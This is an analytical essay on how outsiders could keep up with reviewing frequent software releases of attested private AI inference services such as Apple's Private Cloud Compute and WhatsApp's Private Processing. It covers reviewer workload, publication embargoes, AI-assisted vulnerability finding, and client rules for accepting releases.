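An artifact's lifetime starts at Cloudflare's signature. Cloudflare also checks that each artifact submitted to the log is unique, which should stop Meta from extending an old image's life by logging it again. When one CVM checks another, it gets the time from an authenticated source and tracks it with a timer that the host cannot influence, so a hostile host can't keep an expired release in use by turning back the clock.

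Apple's release rate is harder to establish. Its research tools list every release in the log, and its security guide includes release notes, but there appears to be no published count. Anyone with a suitable Mac could make one. Selmanaj's flaw was fixed in release 5E290.3, but that number doesn't help much in estimating the rate because Apple's build numbers normally include internal builds that never ship.

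Even an exact count of releases would miss some changes. The contents list that ConductAtlas captured in July 2026 includes a chapter on settings that Apple can change while a server is running and on files it sends to servers from the cloud. Two servers could therefore run the same release and behave differently. This might explain why Dittmar and colleagues found a signature check in Apple's published source that the live service did not seem to perform.

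Apple's releases also contain more than they used to. In 2024 Apple described an operating system tailored to running large language models. The 2026 guide has 11 chapters on the applications that run on that system, including video decoding, image generation and speech synthesis. Since June 2026, reviewers have also had to consider a second version of the service, which Apple built for Google's data centres with different processors, graphics chips and host software.

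The model may change less often than the code around it. Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's model from December 2025 to early March 2026 and repeated some of their requests to check for changes. The answers stayed the same, even though a new model was announced in January.

The best public figure for NEAR AI is Miller's statement that teemoon reviewed "dozens" of images. Two dozen images over the roughly 22 weeks from the start of July to the end of November would be slightly more than one a week, and the true rate may be higher. Some of these images are other people's work, such as one published by the SGLang project, which is covered in a review that Miller links to. NEAR AI keeps its configuration files in a separate repository, so it can also change how an image behaves without replacing it.

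### How many reviewers it would take

The number of full-time reviewers a service needs is the effort per review, in engineer-weeks, multiplied by the number of releases per week. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing Private Processing. At that rate, fully reviewing every weekly release would take 12 people with no weeks off, or nearly 14 if each worked 46 weeks a year. NCC Group's longer review took 115 person-days, or 23 working weeks, so repeating it every week would take 23 people.

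Trail of Bits' consultants took four calendar weeks for their review. If separate teams each spent four weeks on one release, they could cover every release between them, but by the time each report appeared, three newer images would be in use and a fourth would be coming out. When Trail of Bits checked Meta's fixes in April 2025, phones accepted a base image for three weeks. If that limit still applies, every report would describe software that phones no longer accepted.

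To report within a week, all 12 people would have to work on the same release. But they could not do all of the work in parallel. For example, a reviewer can't test whether a flaw is exploitable until somebody has found it.

The next table gives the number of full-time reviewers for several schedules. The last column assumes that reviewing only the changes takes one engineer-week, an estimate explained below.

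| Release schedule | Full review of each release | Review of changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 12 | 1 |
| Every two weeks | 6 | 0.5 |
| Every month | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Every quarter | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Apple or Meta could afford twelve specialists, but NEAR AI probably could not, and volunteers certainly could not. The specialists would also waste most of their time rereading code that had not changed since the previous week.

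Reviewers have several chances to find a flaw that survives from one release to the next. MITRE's catalogue entry for Selmanaj's flaw lists every release before the fix as affected, so a careful reviewer could have found it in any of them. Suppose a team fully reviewed one weekly release each quarter, which would take slightly less than one full-time person. Any flaw that lasted 13 weeks or more would be in at least one of the releases they read. A flaw that lasted three weeks would have about a 23% chance (3 in 13) of being in one.

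Quarterly reviews would therefore cover old mistakes fairly well but leave most short-lived ones unexamined. An operator who knew the schedule could also add a backdoor just after one review and remove it before the next. Reviewers can make this harder by choosing releases at random, including old ones.

Apple's quarterly examination is the only commissioned examination of these services with a regular public schedule. Its auditor can keep up because the examination covers procedures, which presumably change more slowly than software, and doesn't involve reading each release's code.

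### Reviewing only the changes

In its follow-up work, Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days checking how Meta had dealt with the firm's 28 findings. This gives a rough idea of the effort needed to review only the changes. If a weekly release took the same effort, one full-time reviewer could keep up.

This is a favourable case because the reviewers already knew the system and what each change was supposed to achieve. Someone reviewing an ordinary release has to work out both. The kernel updates that Meta picks up every week can also contain hundreds of patches, more than any single reviewer could examine in five days. Reviewers would have to trust the kernel's developers for most of these patches and concentrate on the parts that Meta wrote or configured.

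Meta's separate namespaces reduce reviewers' work. If the orchestrator's container has a new hash but its base image does not, a reviewer can skip the base image. An appendix to Apple's guide lists the cryptex, or sealed disk image, in which Apple distributes each application. Reviewers should be able to use this list to see which applications a release affects.

Once reviewers without the source code know which file has changed, they have to compare its old and new binaries. The security company Calif did this with one of the small updates that Apple sends to its devices between full system releases. Calif reports in *Reverse engineering Apple’s silent security fixes* that the update fixed one publicly disclosed flaw in WebKit, Apple's browser engine, and made at least two other security-relevant changes that Apple's advisory did not mention.

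Outsiders can therefore review changes to Apple's software from binaries, and they learn things that they would miss by relying on Apple's notes. The notes on Private Cloud Compute can be equally brief. The catalogue entry for Selmanaj's flaw attributes it to "a path handling issue" and names neither the program nor the missing checks, although it links to a section of Apple's release notes about darwin-init. Sentry published its explanation on 31 July 2026, more than ten weeks after the entry became public. In the meantime, a reviewer could have compared the two releases to understand the fix.

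Server releases are harder to compare than a small browser update. Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple's binaries contain no symbols, the names that indicate what each function does, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds. A compiler can also rearrange code that nobody has edited, so a reviewer may have to examine many insignificant differences.

Even a perfect comparison shows only what changed, and new code can make old code dangerous. For example, adding web search to WhatsApp's service undermined NCC Group's earlier reasoning about prompt injection. A reviewer who read only the code for web search would have found a program that sends short queries to a search company, as Meta intended. To see the danger, the reviewer would also have needed to know that the model reads messages written by strangers, as it did before web search was added.

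The flaw in Intel's live migration feature was similar, because it depended on two functions that shared settings. A reviewer of the import code had to ask what else in the module could write to those settings.

Separate namespaces can make such problems easier to overlook because they encourage people to study one component at a time. They also increase the number of combinations that might run. If phones accept the last three base images and the last three containers, nine pairs are possible, and a reviewer who examines each new file once may not have considered them all. Meta's base images contain a manifest of expected packages, which may rule out some pairs.

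Researchers can catch some interactions with little extra work by saving the tests they write during a full review and running them again on each new release. In these tests, they try to break the operator's promises, for example by sending malformed data to a CVM or looking for a known prompt in the logs. Dittmar and colleagues did something similar when they analysed macOS 15.5 and later confirmed that iOS 26.2 used the same implementation.

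Tests of this kind run old and new code together, so they can expose a broken promise even if nobody has identified the change that caused it. Outsiders can run them on Apple's releases with the research environment. Meta promises that eligible researchers will be able to reproduce each artifact's role in "close-to-production environments". However, a saved test finds only the kinds of failure its author anticipated, and a new feature usually needs new tests.

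### When outsiders receive a release

Reviewers can't start until they have the software. Apple promised in June 2024 to publish each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if "relevant software updates are available". Apple doesn't define the relevant updates, but it probably means updates for iPhones, iPads and Macs. Its server operating system is a reduced version of the software on those devices, so one flaw may affect both the servers and the devices.

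Meta, by contrast, normally gives eligible researchers access to binaries as part of the release process. It makes exceptions in cases such as a release that contains another company's security fix, which Meta received in confidence. Meta then waits until it can publish in coordination with that company, "typically within a 90 day timeframe", so some delays may be longer.

Suppose a Meta base image enters the log on day 0 with such a fix, and that the embargo lasts the full 90 days:

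| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The image enters the log and can start handling requests |
| 7 | Meta releases the next weekly image |
| 21 | Phones stop accepting the first image, if the limit is three weeks |
| 84 | Meta releases the 13th image |
| 90 | The embargo ends and researchers can receive the images |

The embargo would affect all 13 images, because each later image also contains the confidential fix. If Meta published the second image on time, anyone could compare it with the last image from before the embargo and find the change. Researchers would receive all 13 at once, and phones would already have stopped accepting ten of them.

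A second confidential fix could extend the wait. If it arrived on day 60 with its own 90-day embargo, Meta would have to withhold every image from then until day 150. An operator that regularly receives such fixes might rarely be able to show outsiders its current base image. These fixes are most likely to affect the base image, since it contains the operating system. Meta could still publish the application containers on time because the namespaces are separate.

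The effect for Apple depends on how often it releases software, which is unknown. If Apple released weekly and always waited the full 90 days to publish, it too would have 13 unpublished releases at any time. If it released every two months, it would have one or two.

Operators have a good reason for these delays. An attacker who identified a security fix through a comparison like Calif's could exploit the flaw against everyone who had not yet installed the fix.

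Delaying publication mostly protects iPhone owners who are waiting for an update, or other companies that use the same processors and operating system. The AI service's users need less of this protection, because Apple and Meta control their own servers and can install a fix on all of them before publishing it. But during the delay, those users' requests go to software that no outsider has been able to inspect.

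This reasoning doesn't support delaying publication of fixes to code that only the operator uses. When Meta added checks to its own version of the boot program, no other company used that version. Once every server ran the new program and Meta had revoked the old one, prompt publication would have put few people at risk. Meta's rule seems to make this distinction. Apple's wording doesn't require Apple to make it, since Apple could take up to 90 days to publish any release with no relevant software update.

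Late publication still has some value. Most of the code in a 90-day-old release is probably still in use, so a flaw found there may also affect the current release. The deterrence argument also holds, because reviewers could still find a backdoor. But if developers introduced a mistake and removed it within a few weeks, reviewers would learn of it only after it had exposed people's data.

### AI systems as reviewers

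AI models could help reviewers keep up with releases, because one person can run many of them at once. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the best model explained 78% of the flaws when given one change at a time, which is close to how someone would review a weekly release.

Models can also search whole programs. In the spring of 2026, Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search the source code of its Firefox browser, and the model found 271 vulnerabilities, according to Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature*. Many specialists had studied Firefox for years, so the result suggests that much widely read code still contains flaws that AI can find. The Linux kernel, SGLang and vLLM can be searched the same way, because their source is public.

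Calif's researchers used Claude Mythos to help them defeat Memory Integrity Enforcement, a protection built into recent Apple chips to stop attackers from exploiting errors in how programs use memory. Calif notes that Apple spent five years on the protection and found that it disrupted every public chain of attacks against modern versions of iOS. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge* describes their result as the first public bypass of the protection on macOS 26.4.1. By July 2026, Calif had reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple since March, or about two a week.

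These findings concern Macs, and it isn't clear how many also affect Private Cloud Compute, whose operating system leaves out much of macOS. They are also an imperfect test of reviewing binaries, since Apple publishes the source of much of the macOS kernel. But they show that a team with AI can find serious flaws in Apple's best-defended software roughly as fast as Meta releases base images. Such a team could probably make good use of Apple's research environment.

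AI has already been used to review part of the trusted computing base of an attested service. Google's engineers used Gemini in their 2025 review of Intel's TDX module, but the review still took five months. A service with weekly releases would have shipped more than 20 in that time. There appears to be no published AI review of a complete release of any attested AI service, or of SGLang or vLLM as a particular operator configures them. This gap is serious because NEAR AI's attacker relied on a configuration file and a proxy as well as on SGLang.

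False alarms limit how much time AI saves. With Anthropic's security-review tools, Claude Opus 5.5 found flaws that every model had missed in the main test, but each successful report contained more than a dozen findings. Suppose a weekly release contained 50 changes and the AI reported 12 findings for each. Checking all 600 at 15 minutes each would take 150 hours, or nearly four people working full time. The AI would have cut the number of reviewers needed from 12 to four, but an operator that budgeted for one would still fall behind.

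An AI agent can reduce this burden if it can run the software, because it can try to trigger each suspected flaw and discard those it can't reproduce. This favours services with a research environment. The agent would also discard some real flaws, particularly those that depend on server hardware or production settings missing from the environment.

There appears to be no public figure for the cost of reviewing an entire attested release with AI. That cost would include running the model and paying people to check its findings. A small provider might be able to afford to review only the changes each week and search the whole system again whenever a much better model comes out. Searching unchanged code again can be worthwhile, since a newer model in Yang and colleagues' test found many flaws that its predecessor had missed.

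Access to the best models has also been uneven. When Mozilla and Calif did their work, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to partners it had vetted. A large operator can join such a programme much more easily than a volunteer who reviews Venice's code can.

Attackers gain from the same tools, as the AI-assisted exploits Miller describes show. They can try the most promising findings and stop when one works, whereas a reviewer has to consider every plausible finding before vouching for a release. AI should also make it quicker to work out what a security fix changed by comparing the binaries from before and after it. That strengthens the operators' case for withholding releases that contain confidential fixes, and makes it more urgent for everyone else to install those fixes.

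### The wait for fixes

Users benefit from a finding only after somebody fixes the flaw. Attested services depend on a lot of open-source software, so maintainers who don't work for the operator often have to write the fix. A maintainer who receives hundreds of AI-generated reports has to decide which are real and which are urgent, then write and test the fixes.

Well-funded companies also need time to fix flaws. Calif demonstrated its attack on Apple's memory protection about two months before it described the two underlying flaws, because it was waiting for Apple to ship fixes in macOS 26.6. At its pace, Meta would release eight or nine base images in that time. A reviewer who found a flaw in one of Meta's open-source components might have to keep quiet about it while each of those images went into service with the flaw.

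Operators don't always have to wait for the maintainers to fix a flaw. NEAR AI could have blocked the attack on its servers by setting a password, whatever the SGLang project did about the flaw. Operators can also switch off a vulnerable feature or apply their own fix, as Meta did with its boot program.

Each of these changes produces a new release or configuration that somebody has to review. If AI doubled the number of flaws operators fixed each month, reviewers would have to check twice as many fixes, and a hurried fix can introduce a new flaw.

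## Whether users' software refuses code that nobody has reviewed

Apple's devices, WhatsApp and a smaller app called Solstone don't require anyone outside the company to have examined the code before they send data to it. When an operator adds a release to the log, the client (the software on the user's side) checks the release against fixed rules and sends data if it passes.

### What each client requires

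On an Apple device, a program called privatecloudcomputed encrypts a request's key only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the public log, according to Apple's text as copied on ComputerBase. Apple must also authorise the release, but nobody else has to approve it.

Apple kept this arrangement when it expanded into Google's data centres. flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that Apple still holds the signing key and that outsiders cannot reproduce the builds. The lack of reproducible builds would remain a problem even if Apple invited outsiders to approve releases.

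WhatsApp accepts an artifact, such as a base image or a model, if it meets five conditions that Meta lists:

1. It belongs to a namespace that the app trusts.
2. It has not passed the expiry date for that namespace.
3. It has a valid signature from a trusted log key, which shows that Cloudflare logged it.
4. The app has a valid revocation list to check.
5. The artifact is not on that list.

Cloudflare's signature does not mean that Cloudflare read the code. To release code, Meta archives the artifact, has Cloudflare log its hash and only then gives researchers the file. Meta also writes the minimum firmware versions into WhatsApp, so it can change them only by updating the app.

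Solstone is a journal app whose maker, sol pbc, runs the app's AI model on protected machines for people with older computers. According to *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), the company compiles the hash values that the app will accept into the app's open-source code, so it can't switch users to a new server image without publishing a new version of the app. Outsiders can therefore see every change, but they still have to find out what a new hash stands for. Nobody outside the company has yet audited the design or rebuilt the image. The company plans both once it has closed the gaps it knows about.

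| Client | What it accepts | Who can add a release | Outside review required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple devices | Authorised releases in the public log | Apple | No |
| WhatsApp | Logged artifacts that have not expired and that Meta has not revoked | Meta, with Cloudflare's signature | No |
| Solstone | Images that match values compiled into the app | sol pbc, through a new version of the app | No |

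### When a reviewer objects

These clients treat a release that nobody has read the same way as one that several teams have approved. A reviewer who finds a serious flaw can't make the clients reject the release. Only the operator can do that, by revoking the release or updating the client.

If a researcher reports that a base image leaks prompts and Meta agrees, Meta can add the image to its revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. Phones receive the list from the server they are connecting to, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. A dishonest server could therefore keep sending the previous list, and phones could go on accepting the bad image for up to a day.

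If Meta disagrees, phones will accept the image until it expires, and will then accept its successor even if the flaw is still there. The researcher can publish the finding, and users can stop using the feature. According to Meta's table of threats, the list covers images "determined to be externally exploitable". Read literally, that could leave out an image with a flaw that only Meta's own staff could exploit, although the service is supposed to protect users from Meta's staff too.

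An operator that wants to withdraw a release may also have to wait for its users to update their apps. In November 2026, sol pbc introduced a server image that fixed a vulnerability in the kernel and another in how the model server handled media. Apps that had not been updated recognised only the old image, so the company kept the old image running. Even an up-to-date app might connect to either image.

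Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a faster way to retire old releases. The server would supply a daily proof that it was running the newest release, so a client that required the proof would reject an outdated release within about a day. The operator would still decide which release counted as the newest.

### Records that users can inspect

Apple and Meta both let users see a record of what their devices sent. The record is especially useful on Apple devices because, according to Dittmar and colleagues, the system decides in the background whether to send a request to Apple's servers and does not tell the user. They also found no setting that restricts the device to its local models.

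Apple's record is called the Apple Intelligence Report. According to Apple's instructions for the Mac, it covers the last 15 minutes by default, so a user who checks an hour after sending a request would not find that request in it. Users can extend the period to seven days or turn the report off. They can also export it as a structured text file (JSON).

WhatsApp's report is off by default but contains more than most users could interpret. It includes:

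- the messages sent, the AI's response and any web searches;
- the name of the conversation and the country code of the user's phone number;
- the attestation and AMD's certificates;
- Cloudflare's signature, with its time and its epoch, a number that rises by one with each signature.

WhatsApp has already checked the signature by the time it writes the report. A user could also compare the epoch and time with Cloudflare's public records. This could reveal an artifact that Cloudflare had signed but not publicly recorded, which the app's own check would miss.

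Most people would need an expert's help with this, but giving an expert the whole report also means sharing private messages. WhatsApp leaves out locked chats and messages that are no longer available, but users would have to remove any other private messages themselves.

There is little evidence that people use these records. *How to Generate a Report of Apple Intelligence Requests* (2025), on the well-known technology blog Daring Fireball, passed on Apple's instructions. Dittmar and colleagues mention that users can check the software through their logs, but don't describe doing so themselves. There appears to be no published comparison of either company's reports with its log, and no figure for how many people have exported a report.

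### When a gateway does the checking

Many people reach protected machines through a gateway, a server that passes each request to a machine that can run the chosen model. If the gateway can read the requests, its users depend on its checks. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to the dstack framework, describes people who connect this way as "delegating verification". They can still ask the application for an attestation but are not required to.

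A gateway's checks can be much weaker than users assume. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that tests providers' attestations every day, described a gap in NEAR AI's gateway. The gateway verified that each machine behind it was genuine and had up-to-date firmware, but NEAR AI had not given it a list of allowed software releases. Any genuine Intel machine with current firmware would have passed, whatever software it was running.

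Another gateway, RedPill, offered some models under Phala's name, but they ran at NEAR AI or at a provider called Chutes. The attestations from Chutes did not include a hash of the application's configuration, so users could not have matched them to a reviewed release. Venice's published instructions for AI agents that use its service left out the standard verification steps, so an agent following the instructions would have trusted whichever server answered first.

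Checking tools can also have gaps. A tool that Phala publishes for verifying attestations read reports from Nvidia and Intel without checking their signatures, so it could have accepted a forged report. The dashboard relies on the same code, and its results have the same weakness.

Some providers have tried to make delegated checks more dependable. NEAR AI now has an Intel service confirm its attestations, and customers can require that confirmation instead of relying on NEAR AI's word. The service confirms what is running but doesn't review the code. Phala's *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* describes how Phala began requiring checks that it had previously left to each user's policy. This helps people who never write a policy, but they still depend on Phala's infrastructure to run the checks.

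### Requiring reviewers' signatures

Clients could enforce review most directly by rejecting any release that lacks an outside reviewer's signature. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* proposes signed certificates that would let users choose which reviewers to trust, as programmers already can with cargo-vet, a tool for checking that trusted people have reviewed shared code. The client would also have to check the contents of each certificate, because a validly signed one might report a serious flaw.

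Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' proposed log would also accept signed reviews, and some clients could require a signed review before sending data. Their prototype registered 1,550 signed statements per second, so delays would come from reviewing the code rather than from recording the reviews.

No attested AI service appears to require an outside reviewer's signature. Lit Protocol's *Upgrade Governance* describes a similar rule for an attested service outside AI. Two of four signers must approve each release. Before signing, they are supposed to confirm that the image came from reviewed public code, recompute its hash and examine what has changed. Until they approve the release, a separate system withholds the encryption keys that a new machine needs to run it. An unapproved release therefore can't serve anyone, and users' software does not have to change.

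Lit controls all four signing keys, so the rule protects users from a single rogue employee but not from the company. Old releases also stay approved until two signers agree to remove them.

Phala's customers can set up the same arrangement with signers they choose. Phala's *Multisig Governance* warns that urgent fixes then take minutes to hours instead of seconds, but that only covers collecting signatures, and reading the code would take far longer. The signing tool does not check what a hash refers to, so a careless signer could approve a release without knowing what it contains.

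Signers can also block updates, and their power to do so depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 80% chance of approving an urgent fix within a day. If there are three reviewers and all must sign, the fix has a 51% chance of approval that day. The chance rises to 90% if any two of the three are enough, and to 99% with any two of five. The two-of-five rule makes it hard for one reviewer to hold up a fix, but an operator with a bad release would have to persuade or deceive only two people.

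The transparency framework suggests a compromise in which the operator releases the software immediately with a signed promise that a review will follow by a given date. A client could accept the release until that date, then reject it if no review certificate had appeared. The date would have to fall well before the release expired, or the operator could replace the release before the review was due. Users' data would also be at risk until the review was finished.

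The framework's creators surveyed more than 800 non-specialists, who were more comfortable sharing data when a service added outside reviewers. This gives operators some commercial reason to accept the delays, although survey answers may not predict which service people use.

### Waiting before a release becomes valid

A client could instead reject every release until it had been public for, say, seven days, giving reviewers time to object before the release received any data. Phala's upgrade instructions include a delay of this kind, called a timelock, after the signers approve a release. The token that completes an update expires after 14 days, so an operator with a longer timelock has to prepare the update twice. Lit has no timelock, and suggests that customers who want one run their own copy of its software.

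Waiting for review is most harmful when a release fixes a security flaw. The old software has to stay in service for another week while attackers study the published fix. If the operator keeps the fix confidential to prevent this, reviewers can't examine it during that week.

An exception for urgent fixes would let an operator skip the waiting period by presenting a malicious release as a security update. One answer would be to require reviewers' signatures only for releases that skip the wait. Routine updates would not need signatures, so reviewers could concentrate on the releases most open to abuse.

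A waiting period also does not ensure that anyone reviews the code. If a reviewer does find a flaw, the waiting period helps only if that person can stop the release before the period ends.

### Lists kept by client makers

The makers of a client can keep their own list of approved releases, which gives outsiders a veto if those makers are independent of the operator. The May 2026 dashboard describes such a list in hermes-agent, a client that can use NEAR AI's service. For each model, the list specifies the application's configuration, the operating system image and the key of the system that manages encryption keys. When NEAR AI changes one of these, hermes-agent refuses to connect until its maintainers have reviewed and merged an update to the list.

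The client also checks that the model it gets is the one it requested. On 5 May, this check detected that a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 had gone to a Qwen model without notice.

Every new NEAR AI release can cut off hermes-agent's users until the maintainers approve it, even if the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. This may put pressure on the maintainers to approve updates quickly. Their approval shows only that they accepted the new values, which they could do without reading all the code.

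Web browsers show how much influence client makers can have. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to vouch for websites, and browser makers have removed authorities that broke the rules. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues say public certificate logs have helped make the threat of removal effective. The threat works partly because browser makers are mostly separate from the authorities they police.

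Apple and Meta make both the service and the client, so outsiders can't impose a stricter rule by writing a different app. Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off major protections on their Macs to send their own requests to Apple's service. Either company could add a setting that lets users name a reviewer and reject any release that reviewer has not signed. People who turned it on would lose the AI features whenever their reviewer fell behind.
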